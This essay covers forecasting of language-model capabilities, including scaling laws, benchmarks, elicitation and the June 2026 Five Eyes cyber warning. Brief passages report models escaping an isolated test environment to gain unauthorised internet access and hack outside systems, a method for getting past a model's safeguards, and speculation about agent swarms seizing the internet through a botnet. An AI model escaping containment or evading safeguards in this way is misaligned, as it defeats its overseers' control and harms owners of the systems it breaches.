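# Forecasting what large language models will be able to do, and why the assessments remain uncertain

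## What a capability forecast has to predict

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating what is likely to come next. Such models now draft letters, write software and answer examination questions in law and chemistry, and their makers release new ones every few months. A capability forecast is a claim about what these models will be able to do at some later time. Governments want such forecasts because they are slow to act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written for policymakers, points out that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft and put into effect.

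*Capability* here means what a model can do on a stated kind of task when someone prompts and equips it well. The definition includes these conditions because what a model can do depends on them. Similarly, a person who can cook dinner for four in a home kitchen may not be able to cook for forty over a campfire, so a host needs to know more than that the person can cook.

### How a model gets its abilities

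Training starts with text, most of it from public web pages. Software cuts the text into *tokens* (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its *weight*, and a large model has billions or trillions of weights.

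During pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Puscas's primer for diplomats, *Large Language Models and International Security*, gives the example of a sentence that begins "United Nations is an", where "international organization" should be the most likely continuation. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats the process with the next stretch of text. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

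A program that has to guess the next word of a chemistry textbook will guess better if its weights encode some chemistry, so training it to predict text well also develops other abilities. Nobody enters the chemistry, or any grammar, by hand. In another of Puscas's examples, the words likely to follow "bank" differ depending on whether it comes after "river" or "savings", and the model learns to represent the two uses differently.

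A pre-trained model can continue text but is not yet very good at following instructions, so developers train it further in a phase called post-training. They may train the model on instructions paired with good responses. They may also ask people to rank several of the model's answers, train a second model to predict the rankings, and use its scores to train the first. For mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is right, they can reward correct answers directly.

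The developer then builds the model into a product with other parts, such as web search, a calculator or a program that lets the model work through a long task in steps. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and tend to do better on hard problems when they have more computing time for it. So the same weights can perform quite differently with different tools and computing time, and a model's useful abilities can grow after training.

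Developers do not code a language model's abilities by hand, and they have to test a new model to find out what it can do. They have every weight of the model but cannot tell from the weights whether it can balance a chemical equation, because the relevant information is spread across the whole network. The training objective is little help either, since predicting the next word and being useful to a chemist are only partly the same aim. Formulas known as scaling laws let developers estimate in advance how the average prediction error will fall as models grow, but that error does not show which tasks a model will be able to do. Researchers use the term *emergent capabilities* for abilities that they could not have predicted even with full information about the training.

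### Tests, and what a result means

Evaluators usually measure capability with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, describes a common version in which evaluators put hundreds of questions to a model and a program marks the answers. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model can sometimes pick the right option by a shortcut. Open-ended questions reveal more, but they are harder to grade because many different answers may be valid.

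When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer show which model is better or whether models have improved. This is called *saturation*. Scores level off even if models keep improving, so the plateau is easily misread as a halt in progress. Benchmarks can also suffer from *contamination*, which occurs when the test questions were in the training data. The score then reflects memory as well as skill, as it would for a pupil who had seen the exam the night before.

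One well-checked success shows that a model can do a task, but a low score is harder to interpret, because it can come from the model or from the way the evaluator used it. *Elicitation* means bringing out what a model can do through prompts, tools, further training and computing time. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats it as a guard against underestimating models. Some failures are easy to fix, such as when the software has cut off half the instructions or the model declines a task it could perform. Others persist through every attempt, and even then the next evaluator may find a better method. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have drawn previously hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. A failure therefore shows only that these evaluators did not get the model to do the task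 with the methods and equipment they had.

A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability at a given date. A model can lose this label as more capable models appear, even if its own performance stays the same.

*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with a model than with the other resources they have, such as the internet. If a driver reaches an unfamiliar address in 35 minutes with a paper map and in 30 with satellite navigation, the uplift from satellite navigation is five minutes. Comparing satellite navigation with having no directions would give a much larger number, but that would be the wrong comparison because the driver has a map.

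A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government is meant to act. Similarly, a riverside town might mark a height on its bridge and agree to close the flood gates when the water reaches it, so that nobody has to debate the decision while the river is rising. A usable threshold for AI needs a stated ability, a way to tell whether a model has it, and an action that follows.

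### Four questions in one

Forecasts of AI progress often fail to separate four questions: what score the next models will get, what they will be able to do in practice, what people will achieve with them, and what harm or benefit will follow. To see the difference, suppose a college that trains technicians to test drinking water gives them a written exam in laboratory methods. The questions cover how to prepare a dilution, how to calibrate a meter, and what to suspect when a sample of pure water tests positive for a contaminant. The pass mark is 80 out of 100, and today's best model gets 70.

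Whether next year's model will pass the exam is the narrowest of the four questions and the easiest to check afterwards, but the forecaster still has to specify which edition of the exam, how many attempts, and whether the model may search the web or use a calculator. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) deals with this by making two forecasts for the same benchmark. The "low-elicitation" forecast uses only results from one simple set-up, the same for every model. The "high-elicitation" forecast adds the best results from public leaderboards, where each team equips its model as it chooses. The uniform set-up makes the models easier to compare but understates what a determined user could get from them. The leaderboard results are closer to the real public frontier, but some of the rise may come from better equipment rather than better models. Neither approach is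 wrong, but a forecast is hard to score unless the forecaster specifies which one it uses.

Even if the new model passes, it may still be of little use at the bench. Exam questions usually supply everything the candidate needs, but a working technician has to deal with a missing reading, a meter that has been dropped, and results that have been drifting for days. Finding the fault takes an afternoon, and a mistake in the first hour can spoil the rest. Bengio and colleagues call this difference between performance on tests and in real settings the "evaluation gap". They also call current abilities "jagged", meaning that a model may do well on some hard tasks and fail on others that look simple. The college can treat a human candidate's pass as evidence of practical skill because people who explain calibration well have usually calibrated something. A model that explains it well may not be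 able to do it, so its pass is weaker evidence.

How much the model helps the trainees is a separate question from its exam score, because it also depends on the trainees. Suppose that 60 in 100 find the fault in a test rig when they have textbooks and the internet, and 68 in 100 do when they also have the model. The uplift is eight percentage points, whatever the model scored on the exam. It could be close to zero if the trainees mainly lack manual skill rather than knowledge, or if they do not know what to ask. It could be negative if they trust a fluent wrong answer. Experienced technicians might gain less than beginners, or more, since they can tell which suggestions are worth following. Uplift also depends on the comparison group, because if its "other resources" include last year's model, the new one has to improve on that too. A threshold of "meaningful help to a novice" is therefore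 a threshold on uplift, and an exam score alone cannot show whether a model has reached it.

Finally, whether anyone's drinking water gets safer depends on how many laboratories adopt the model, whether faulty tests were causing trouble in the first place, and whether a second laboratory was already catching the errors. The same applies to misuse. A model might give real help with a dangerous task but lead to little harm because few people intend harm, they lack materials, or defences work. A modest uplift might also matter a great deal because very many people have access to it. Estimating harm therefore requires facts about people and institutions as well as about capability and uplift.

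Some invented numbers show how quickly confidence drains away along this chain. Say a forecaster gives 90% to the next model passing the exam, 60% to a passing model also being able to diagnose real faults, 50% to such a model noticeably helping trainees, and 20% to that help leading to fewer faulty water reports across the region. The probability that all four happen is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.054,

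or about 5%. This is the probability of one complete route and not of fewer faulty reports as such, since better instruments could also bring them about, or a model that failed the exam but helped anyway. Still, a reader who hears only the 90% and takes it as a statement about water safety has been badly misled by an entirely reasonable forecast.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, make a related distinction between stages in time. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the model, then is deployed in widely used products, and later has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The stage a planner should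 watch depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should follow the capability itself, because a dangerous ability can matter before many people have it, while labour and education policy can wait for economic signs.

### Dates, events and ranges

A forecast by date predicts the level of capability at a fixed time, such as the best score any model will have reached on the water exam by the end of 2028. A forecast by event predicts when a model will first reach a fixed level, such as a score of 90. If S(t) is the best score any model has reached by time t, and T is the first time a model reaches 90, then T falls on or before t exactly when S(t) is at least 90, so a consistent forecaster must give both statements the same probability.

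The two forms can nevertheless give very different impressions of uncertainty. If a forecaster is unsure of the score by four points either way and scores rise by 20 points a year, the date is uncertain by about ten weeks either way. If scores rise by only two points a year, the date is uncertain by two years either way. Slow progress therefore makes the date look very uncertain even when the forecaster knows the level fairly well, and fast progress makes the date look fairly certain even when the level is not well known. Unlike a forecast by date, an event forecast also has to allow for the possibility that the event never happens.

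Both forms are useful. An agency that reviews its plans in 2028 wants to know the likely level in that year, while one that needs two years to put a safeguard in place cares more about the chance that the event happens within two years. Either kind of forecast must be specific enough to check later. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms have to turn a broad idea such as human-level AI into concrete, checkable criteria. These criteria are narrower and easier to meet, which probably makes the predicted dates earlier than those from surveys that use a broader definition.

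Finally, a forecast may give a point estimate, such as "2031", or a range, such as "an 80% chance that it happens between 2028 and 2040", which leaves a 20% chance that it happens earlier, later or never. Two forecasters can share a median of 2031, meaning that each thinks earlier and later equally likely, while one puts nearly all the probability between 2030 and 2032 and the other spreads it from 2027 to beyond 2045. Only the wider forecast gives an agency with a two-year lead time much reason to start now. Some ranges cover only the scatter around a trend that the forecaster assumes will continue, and these will be too narrow if the trend may break.

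## Why defence analysts say future abilities cannot be known

Defence and security analysts often begin by warning that nobody knows where AI is going. Three such warnings from 2024 and 2025 sound alike, but they were written for different purposes and concern different unknowns.

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers called it "a fool's errand" to predict exactly how and when catastrophic risks would develop, because progress in both AI and biotechnology is inherently uncertain. They wrote *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* for the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington. The report came out in August 2024, after several public figures had put dates on AI-assisted biological attacks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had told Congress in July 2023 of a "substantial risk" that AI would greatly widen the range of people able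 to mount a large attack within two to three years. Drexel and Withers examined whether such claims were true. They judged that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been marginal, citing RAND's red-team trial of January 2024 among other studies, and named four capabilities to monitor instead of trying to predict the risks.

The second example is a short scoping study that the British Ministry of Defence and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office commissioned from RAND Europe in March 2024. They wanted a first look at the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI, because most earlier research had dealt with battlefield tactics or civilian questions. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) lists "deep uncertainty" about AI's impacts among its most important findings. In decision research, the phrase means that experts cannot agree on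 the right model of events or on the probabilities. Black and colleagues still ranked the issues and identified some that needed urgent action, but they advised the government to revise the ranking as evidence improved.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay for American national security leaders, RAND researchers Chorev and Predd (2025) wrote that no one can know with certainty the exact trajectory of AI or precisely how it will transform national security. Their main concern was planning. Before the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take. Chorev and Predd therefore asked leaders to prepare for hard cases whether or not they expect much from AI.

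Black and colleagues were writing about AI's impacts. The other two works also refer to progress in the technology itself, but they claim only that nobody can predict the future exactly or with certainty. That claim is modest. Finance ministries cannot predict the exact course of the oil price either, but they still budget for it. Concluding that no useful forecast of AI is possible would require a further argument.

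### The chain of unknowns

The reasons that defence analysts give can be combined into an argument that future abilities cannot be known. To predict a future threat from today's situation, a forecaster has to estimate what developers will put into their models, what abilities will result, what users will get out of the models, and what effect this will have. Developers and governments also keep some of the relevant facts secret at every step.

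The inputs are mainly computing power, money and data. A forecaster can extend past spending into the future, but governments can suddenly change the conditions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a news analysis, suggested that American companies might hesitate to show their most capable models for fear of further intervention. Rivals' inputs are also hard to count, because a developer can save on research by training its model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges with its models. If the accusation is right, an analyst who estimated those companies' progress from their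 chips and budgets would have underestimated it.

Developers have to test a model to find out what it can do, so even a forecaster who knew the inputs to a model would not know which abilities they would produce. Forecasting is harder in biology because the tools around the model may change too. Drexel and Withers point out that automated laboratories may reduce the need for hands-on experience, so the practical value of a model's advice could change even if the model stays the same.

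A released model may turn out to do more than its developer found. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic reported 1,000 hours of testing in which nobody found a universal way around its safeguards, according to the trade news site CyberScoop. Within days the US government had ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access. Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, written for CNN, reported that Anthropic believed officials had learnt of a method for getting past the safeguards. Both accounts can be true, because a method that works only for some requests is not universal, but the testing had evidently not established what users could get the model to do. Users can also combine models. The Japanese company Sakana AI sells a program that switches between publicly available models, and claims that it reaches the level of Anthropic's restricted Mythos. If so,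 testing each model separately would understate what the public can already do.

The effects of an AI system depend on people and institutions as well as on its abilities. Black (2026) argues in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* that social, organisational, cultural, doctrinal and technical factors together will determine how far AI disturbs the military balance. An army that buys a capable system without changing its command structure may gain little from it. Criminal and terrorist uses face other obstacles. Drexel and Withers describe a dispute among biosecurity experts that predates language models. The less worried experts think making and using a biological weapon is far harder in practice than most people realise, and point to the absence of major attacks in recent decades. The more worried cite experiments that seem to show that some of the work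 has become much easier. Analysts who agree about a model's abilities could therefore still disagree about how dangerous it is.

Secrecy makes each of these estimates harder. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models that it has not shown to anyone. Axios also reported that China and Japan had narrowed the gap with the American leaders faster than intelligence agencies had expected. It named no source, and the agencies' earlier estimates are not public, so outsiders cannot check the claim or tell how large any error was. If the report is right, even organisations with unusual access to secrets underestimated their rivals' progress.

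### Missing facts and choices not yet made

These unknowns differ in whether more information could remove them. More testing brings evaluators closer to knowing what an existing model can do. Someone already knows what a rival laboratory has built, and espionage, defectors or an agreement to share test results could reveal it. It is harder to predict how a given amount of computing power will turn into ability, because the model does not exist yet, but smaller training experiments give some evidence.

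Future budgets, export controls, attacks and defences depend on decisions that people have not yet made, so present data cannot include those decisions. Forecasters can still assign probabilities to them, as they do for elections. Some outcomes are also more predictable in the short term. A company that has ordered chips and is building a data centre has determined much of its computing power for next year, but not its spending in 2032.

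Choices also respond to forecasts. In June 2026 the American cyber defence agency CISA cut the deadline for government officials to deal with serious vulnerabilities in their networks to three days, citing AI threats. If other organisations do the same, attackers with better models may achieve less than predicted, partly because people believed the prediction. Black and colleagues allow for this when they write that their priority issues could turn out as risks or as opportunities, depending on how quickly and effectively states adapt. When outcomes depend on such responses, a conditional forecast is more informative than a plain one. An analyst might estimate the damage if hospitals take three months to repair a known flaw, and again if they take three days. Hospitals could then see how much difference faster repairs would make, which a single averaged figure would hide.

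### Whether a useful range is possible

It is tempting to conclude that a forecast with so many uncertain steps must be worthless. Some invented numbers show why this does not follow. Suppose an estimate is the product of five quantities, and each could easily be double or half the forecaster's best guess. If all five errors go the same way, the estimate is wrong by a factor of

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32.

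If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so the combined error grows only with the square root of their number. For five errors of a factor of two each, the typical combined error is a factor of 2 to the power √5, or about 4.7. An estimate within a factor of five is crude, but many planners work with less accurate ones.

The true figure for AI is probably between these two. Competition between states could raise spending, secrecy and military adoption together, which would push several errors in the same direction. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right five quantities and combined them correctly. Under deep uncertainty, experts disagree about which quantities to use and how to combine them, and this is a better reason for scepticism than the number of steps.

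Whether a range of estimates is useful depends on the decision. Suppose a hospital group can replace its old computer systems for £2 million, and that doing so would prevent £20 million of damage if capable attackers appear within three years. The replacement is worth the money if the probability of that is above 10%. If one expert puts it at 15% and another at 70%, both should recommend the replacement despite their disagreement. If the estimates run from 2% to 70%, they fall on both sides of the 10% threshold, so the group has a reason to pay for better evidence.

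The analysts who deny certainty still give ranges. Chorev and Predd write that leaders could be forced to deal with disruptive events within the decade, and perhaps during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Drexel and Withers think states are unlikely to mount large-scale biological attacks in the near term, but that language models "may soon" help non-state groups obtain dangerous agents. The lack of probabilities weakens these judgements. "Could" can mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and the hospital group would act differently in each case.

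An agency can refuse to predict the 2030s and still consistently warn about the coming months, because much of what determines the outcome over a few months is already settled. The chips are in place, and developers have trained the next models or are training them. The open questions are mostly who will get access and what they will do with it. A public warning from June 2026 is a test of how much an agency can responsibly claim over that shorter period.

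### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026, six senior officials from its cyber security agencies signed a three-page statement for business and government leaders. The agencies expect frontier models to exceed the industry's current expectations and to transform both attack and defence (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They continue: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

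The sentence is unclear about what will happen within months. It could mean that models will exceed expectations, or that attack and defence will be transformed, which might take longer. Towards the end, the agencies use the same contrast for a third claim, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. This claim is about how often an organisation should review its plans, and it could be true even if no dramatic new model appeared. Of the three claims, it is the only one in the short summary accompanying the Australian Signals Directorate's announcement, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026). The directorate's cyber centre was one of the signatories.

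Press accounts of the agencies' warning were bolder than the warning itself. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* described it as a warning about models capable of wreaking havoc that were "months away" from public availability, a phrase the agencies had not used. Regan reported that models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, a former intelligence officer wrote that the warning concerned systems that would let a non-expert coordinate a complex intrusion, though the agencies had written only that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors. A forecaster would need a different test for each of these claims, since some could come true while others did not.

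The agencies give no probability or test result and name no model. Satter, in the Reuters report *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, found the statement light on details and mostly a repetition of core security advice. CyberScoop noted that the statement also cites no classified sources. The signatories may have known more than they published. An executive order of 2 June had directed two of the agencies involved, CISA and the National Security Agency, to assess the cyber abilities of frontier models in classified settings, and had asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the statement drew on any such testing. They have to decide how far to trust the agencies' judgement, but the agencies' record on AI forecasts is also mostly secret.

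One of the readings can at least be turned into a forecast that readers could check in February 2027. CyberScoop says openly downloadable models are about six to eight months behind the leading companies' models. If so, an ability that existed only in a restricted model in June 2026 would be available for anyone to download between December 2026 and February 2027. The site gives no source for the lag, and an average over many skills may not hold for hacking.

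The experts who doubted the danger had mostly spoken before the Five Eyes statement, in response to the alarm over Anthropic's models. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, when Anthropic announced Mythos and described it as extremely adept at finding security flaws, Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology told reporters that many cybersecurity professors regarded it as roughly what they had expected. On 15 June, a week before the statement, dozens of security specialists published an open letter against the government's restrictions on Fable 5, writing that models of the Mythos class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories held that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Chinese models such as Kimi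 2.7 could reproduce the ability that had alarmed officials. Stamos, who defended Fable 5, nevertheless said that only the Mythos models could go from showing that a flaw was exploitable to running a complete attack on their own.

These objections weaken part of the warning and strengthen another part. If older and openly available models already have most of the ability, restricting one company's product will achieve little, and talk of an imminent transformation looks exaggerated because similar tools have existed for some time. But attackers would also not have to wait, so a warning of "months" would be late. The signatories disputed that the new models were special, though they did not claim that language models were poor at hacking. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who took the Five Eyes message seriously, made a compatible point when she told Regan that attention was on Anthropic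 but another developer could produce the next highly capable model.

Soon afterwards, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into outside systems. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS describe this as the first publicly known case of its kind. The incident makes it hard to argue that serious AI hacking is years away. It is much weaker evidence about what criminals can do, because the models belonged to a leading developer with far more computing power and expertise than most gangs can obtain.

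The statement is therefore a poor forecast, because nobody could say what date or observation would prove it wrong, but it is better as advice. The agencies ask organisations to install security updates faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, replace unsupported systems and rehearse their response to a breach. They say that none of this is new, and most of it would help under any of the readings, including the sceptical one.

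### The demand for demonstrated evidence

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei raised the possibility that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published later that month, responds to claims of this kind. Its author accepts that they deserve serious investigation, but asks analysts to judge demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately. When the possible outcome is human extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems tolerable, but the severity of an outcome is very little evidence of how likely it is.

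The author uses an episode from 1942 as a model. Scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others examined whether such a reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it. Their calculations showed that it could not, and the first bomb test went ahead three years later.

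This separation is useful in the botnet case. An analyst would first ask what agents have done, for instance whether any group of them has kept control of many hijacked machines while defenders tried to remove it. The analyst would then estimate separately the chance that someone lets this happen within a year and the damage it would do. A person can accept that the damage would be enormous and still think the event unlikely, or accept that agents have the ability but think defenders would probably respond. Much of the argument about the Five Eyes statement would have been clearer if these questions had been separated, because the doubters and the agencies may have disagreed very little about what existing models could do.

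The 1942 comparison is less helpful for predicting models that do not exist yet. Bethe and Konopinski had equations for the gain and loss of energy, so they could rule the disaster out before anyone built a bomb. No comparable equation gives an upper limit on what a future language model will be able to do. Attackers and defenders also change their behaviour in response to forecasts, unlike the atmosphere. A demand for demonstrated capability can be met only after some model has the capability. If an organisation needs three years to replace its old systems and openly available models are less than a year behind the frontier, waiting for the demonstration means starting too late.

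Some failures might not be visible even then. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology. The respondents could not agree on whether a loss of control over advanced AI would be noticeable before it mattered. They did agree that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems, so the evidence the critics ask for would often have to come from the companies that build the models. The survey's foreword also discusses 1942, but to make a different point. It describes the physicist Arthur Compton as having to put a number on the risk and then decide whether to go ahead. Most respondents estimated catastrophic risk at or above the level they personally found acceptable. The survey is informative about what respondents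 believe, but it cannot replace a test of what models can do. It also had the support of the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in large AI experiments.

The same demand for evidence applies to people who want to use AI and to those who fear it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises the field of AI safety for using the vocabulary of safety engineering to justify unverified claims about AI capabilities. It also warns that armed forces that skip basic safety-engineering checks will endanger soldiers and civilians. A ministry could make a mistake by acting on an unsupported claim that a model can plan an operation reliably, just as it could by acting on an unsupported claim that a model can take over the internet.

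How much evidence to require should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Installing updates within days takes little effort and is useful even if the feared model never arrives, so a vague warning from competent people may be reason enough. Cutting off a product for all its users is disruptive, including for people who were using it to repair their own software. Regan reports that in June 2026 dozens of researchers and executives asked the US government for an "open, scientific and transparent process" of risk assessment for measures like this.

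## Training experiments: what scaling laws predict and what they miss

Training a leading model costs so much that a developer can usually do it only once for each design. Developers therefore first train many small models, fit a scaling law to the models' prediction errors, and extrapolate to the larger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known scaling law to more than 400 training runs at the AI company DeepMind. They trained models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

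### The formula, term by term

The law has three terms:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the *loss*, the model's average prediction error over a large amount of text. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. A probability of 1 gives an error of zero, a probability of a half gives 0.69 and a probability of a tenth gives 2.30. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. From their runs, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

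E is the error that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because most sentences can continue in several sensible ways. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and doubling the number of weights shrinks it by about 21%. B/D^b is the extra error from limited training text, and doubling the amount of text shrinks it by about 18%. Neither term ever reaches zero, and each doubling removes less error than the one before.

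A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text, because the computing power for training is roughly proportional to N × D. DeepMind had earlier trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher the formula gives

1.690 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993.

Most of the avoidable error comes from training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used about the same computing power as Gopher to train a model called Chinchilla, with only 70 billion weights but 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts an error of 1.937 for this model. Chinchilla did have a lower error than Gopher on every part of a large mixed collection of text.

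Researchers can forecast the loss before a large run because it is an average over a huge number of small predictions. One skill may improve early in a series of models and another late, but the average falls smoothly, and small runs are enough to estimate the curve. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested one such estimate using three versions of the models' weight counts, which differed by up to 15.2%, and found that the fitted values and the recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per weight hardly changed.

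A smooth curve can still mislead outside the range of the experiments. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues fitted an earlier law, mostly to much smaller models. It implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built several very large models along those lines, including Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to a training setting that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. Hoffmann and colleagues' own methods also disagree more as models get larger. Two of them recommend 20 billion and 27 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights, but 292 trillion and about 1,400 trillion for one with 10 trillion weights.

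Developers do not always follow the recommended ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the ratio minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may train a small model for much longer, because a small model is cheaper to run.

### Why a lower error does not give a task score

The formula predicts a loss less than 3% lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. A forecaster could not have used the formula to predict whether the gain would be one point, seven or twenty.

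Loss is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, partly because it counts every token equally. In a worked solution to a chemistry problem, most tokens are ordinary wording, and only a few are the numbers and symbols that determine the answer. A model can lower its loss considerably by predicting the wording better. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design and sources of text, but mixed the sources in different proportions. With equal computing power, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. The researchers also found published models with the same loss but different scores.

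Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found that loss can be a poor guide to benchmark performance. They ranked 18 models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, by loss on ordinary web text and by score on each of six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The rank correlation between loss and benchmark score, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged only 0.36. This is a harsher test than a comparison within one series, because the models differ in post-training as well as size, but a government comparing rival developers' models would face the same difficulty.

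### An answer that needs twenty correct steps

The way evaluators mark a test can also hide progress. Suppose a trainee at the water-testing college asks a model for a calibration that takes 20 steps, and the result is right only if every step is. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of complete success is p^20:

- 0.80^20 ≈ 1%
- 0.90^20 ≈ 12%
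- 0.99^20 ≈ 82%

Accuracy per step rises by 10 points from the first model to the second and by 9 points from the second to the third, while complete success rises by 11 points and then by 70. Someone who saw only the final answers would think that the models had long failed at the task and then suddenly learnt it.

A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. The model with 80% accuracy per step solves about one problem in 87. On a test of 100 such problems, it has nearly a one-in-three chance of scoring zero, the same score as a model that cannot do any of the steps.

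Multiplying the accuracies of the steps also magnifies forecasting errors. A forecast of 97% accuracy per step, give or take two percentage points, is precise by most standards, but it puts the chance of completing the whole calibration correctly anywhere from 36% to 82%.

In real tasks, some mistakes do not matter, and a model that checks its work can correct others. Errors also tend to cluster, because a model that misreads the problem will probably get several steps wrong at once. These effects make complete success more likely than the simple calculation suggests, so the actual rise may start earlier and be less steep.

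### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

In 2022 Wei and colleagues documented abilities that seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain scale. Hu, Pan and colleagues explain in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) that such abilities are hard to predict because, if all the smaller models perform equally badly, their scores give no sign of later improvement. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied to Wei's group that apparent jumps can come from the scoring. If a model gets credit only for fully correct answers, gradual improvement can look sudden, as in the calibration example.

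Rescoring can settle whether a model was improving before its final scores moved. If evaluators give credit for each correct step, and that credit rises smoothly through the supposed jump, then the skill improved gradually and the earlier models' results did contain a warning. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used a smoother measure, the average logarithm of the pass rate, to forecast how GPT-4, released in 2023, would perform on a set of short programming problems. The company extrapolated from runs that used up to a thousand times less computing power. The average followed a smooth trend, though some individual problems did not.

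Rescoring does not help a user who needs the whole answer. A calibration with 18 of 20 steps correct still gives a wrong reading. A trainee who gets a usable calibration 12% of the time will probably stop asking the model, but at 82% may start to rely on it. That jump is real for the trainee, and for a security planner who worries about completed tasks.

Krajewski and colleagues also cite work by Du and colleagues (2024) that links some jumps to real breaks at particular levels of loss, so rescoring does not show that every jump is an illusion. A smooth measure is much easier to find after a jump than before it, because evaluators have to know which steps matter and have some way to score them.

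The phrase "emergent abilities" has also caused confusion outside computer science. In an essay in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), a collection on dissuading states from building biological weapons, Alex John London argues that the phrase created avoidable strategic uncertainty because both words are ambiguous. "Emergent" can mean that nobody predicted something, or that something new came into existence. "Ability" can mean a task that people can use the system for, or an internal capacity, such as reasoning about causes, that explains its success. In its mildest sense, the phrase means that nobody knows how well a larger model will score on a new task. In its strongest sense, it means that larger models develop new internal capacities, and might then find toxins or pathogens that humans could not.

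London worries about how governments will react. Officials who believe the bold claim may decide that non-proliferation is hopeless, or that a state developing language models is violating the ban on biological weapons. They may also stop weighing probabilities and try to prevent the worst outcome by any means, including restrictions on researchers' liberties. If the evidence supports only the mild claim, these reactions would be harmful and based on a misunderstanding.

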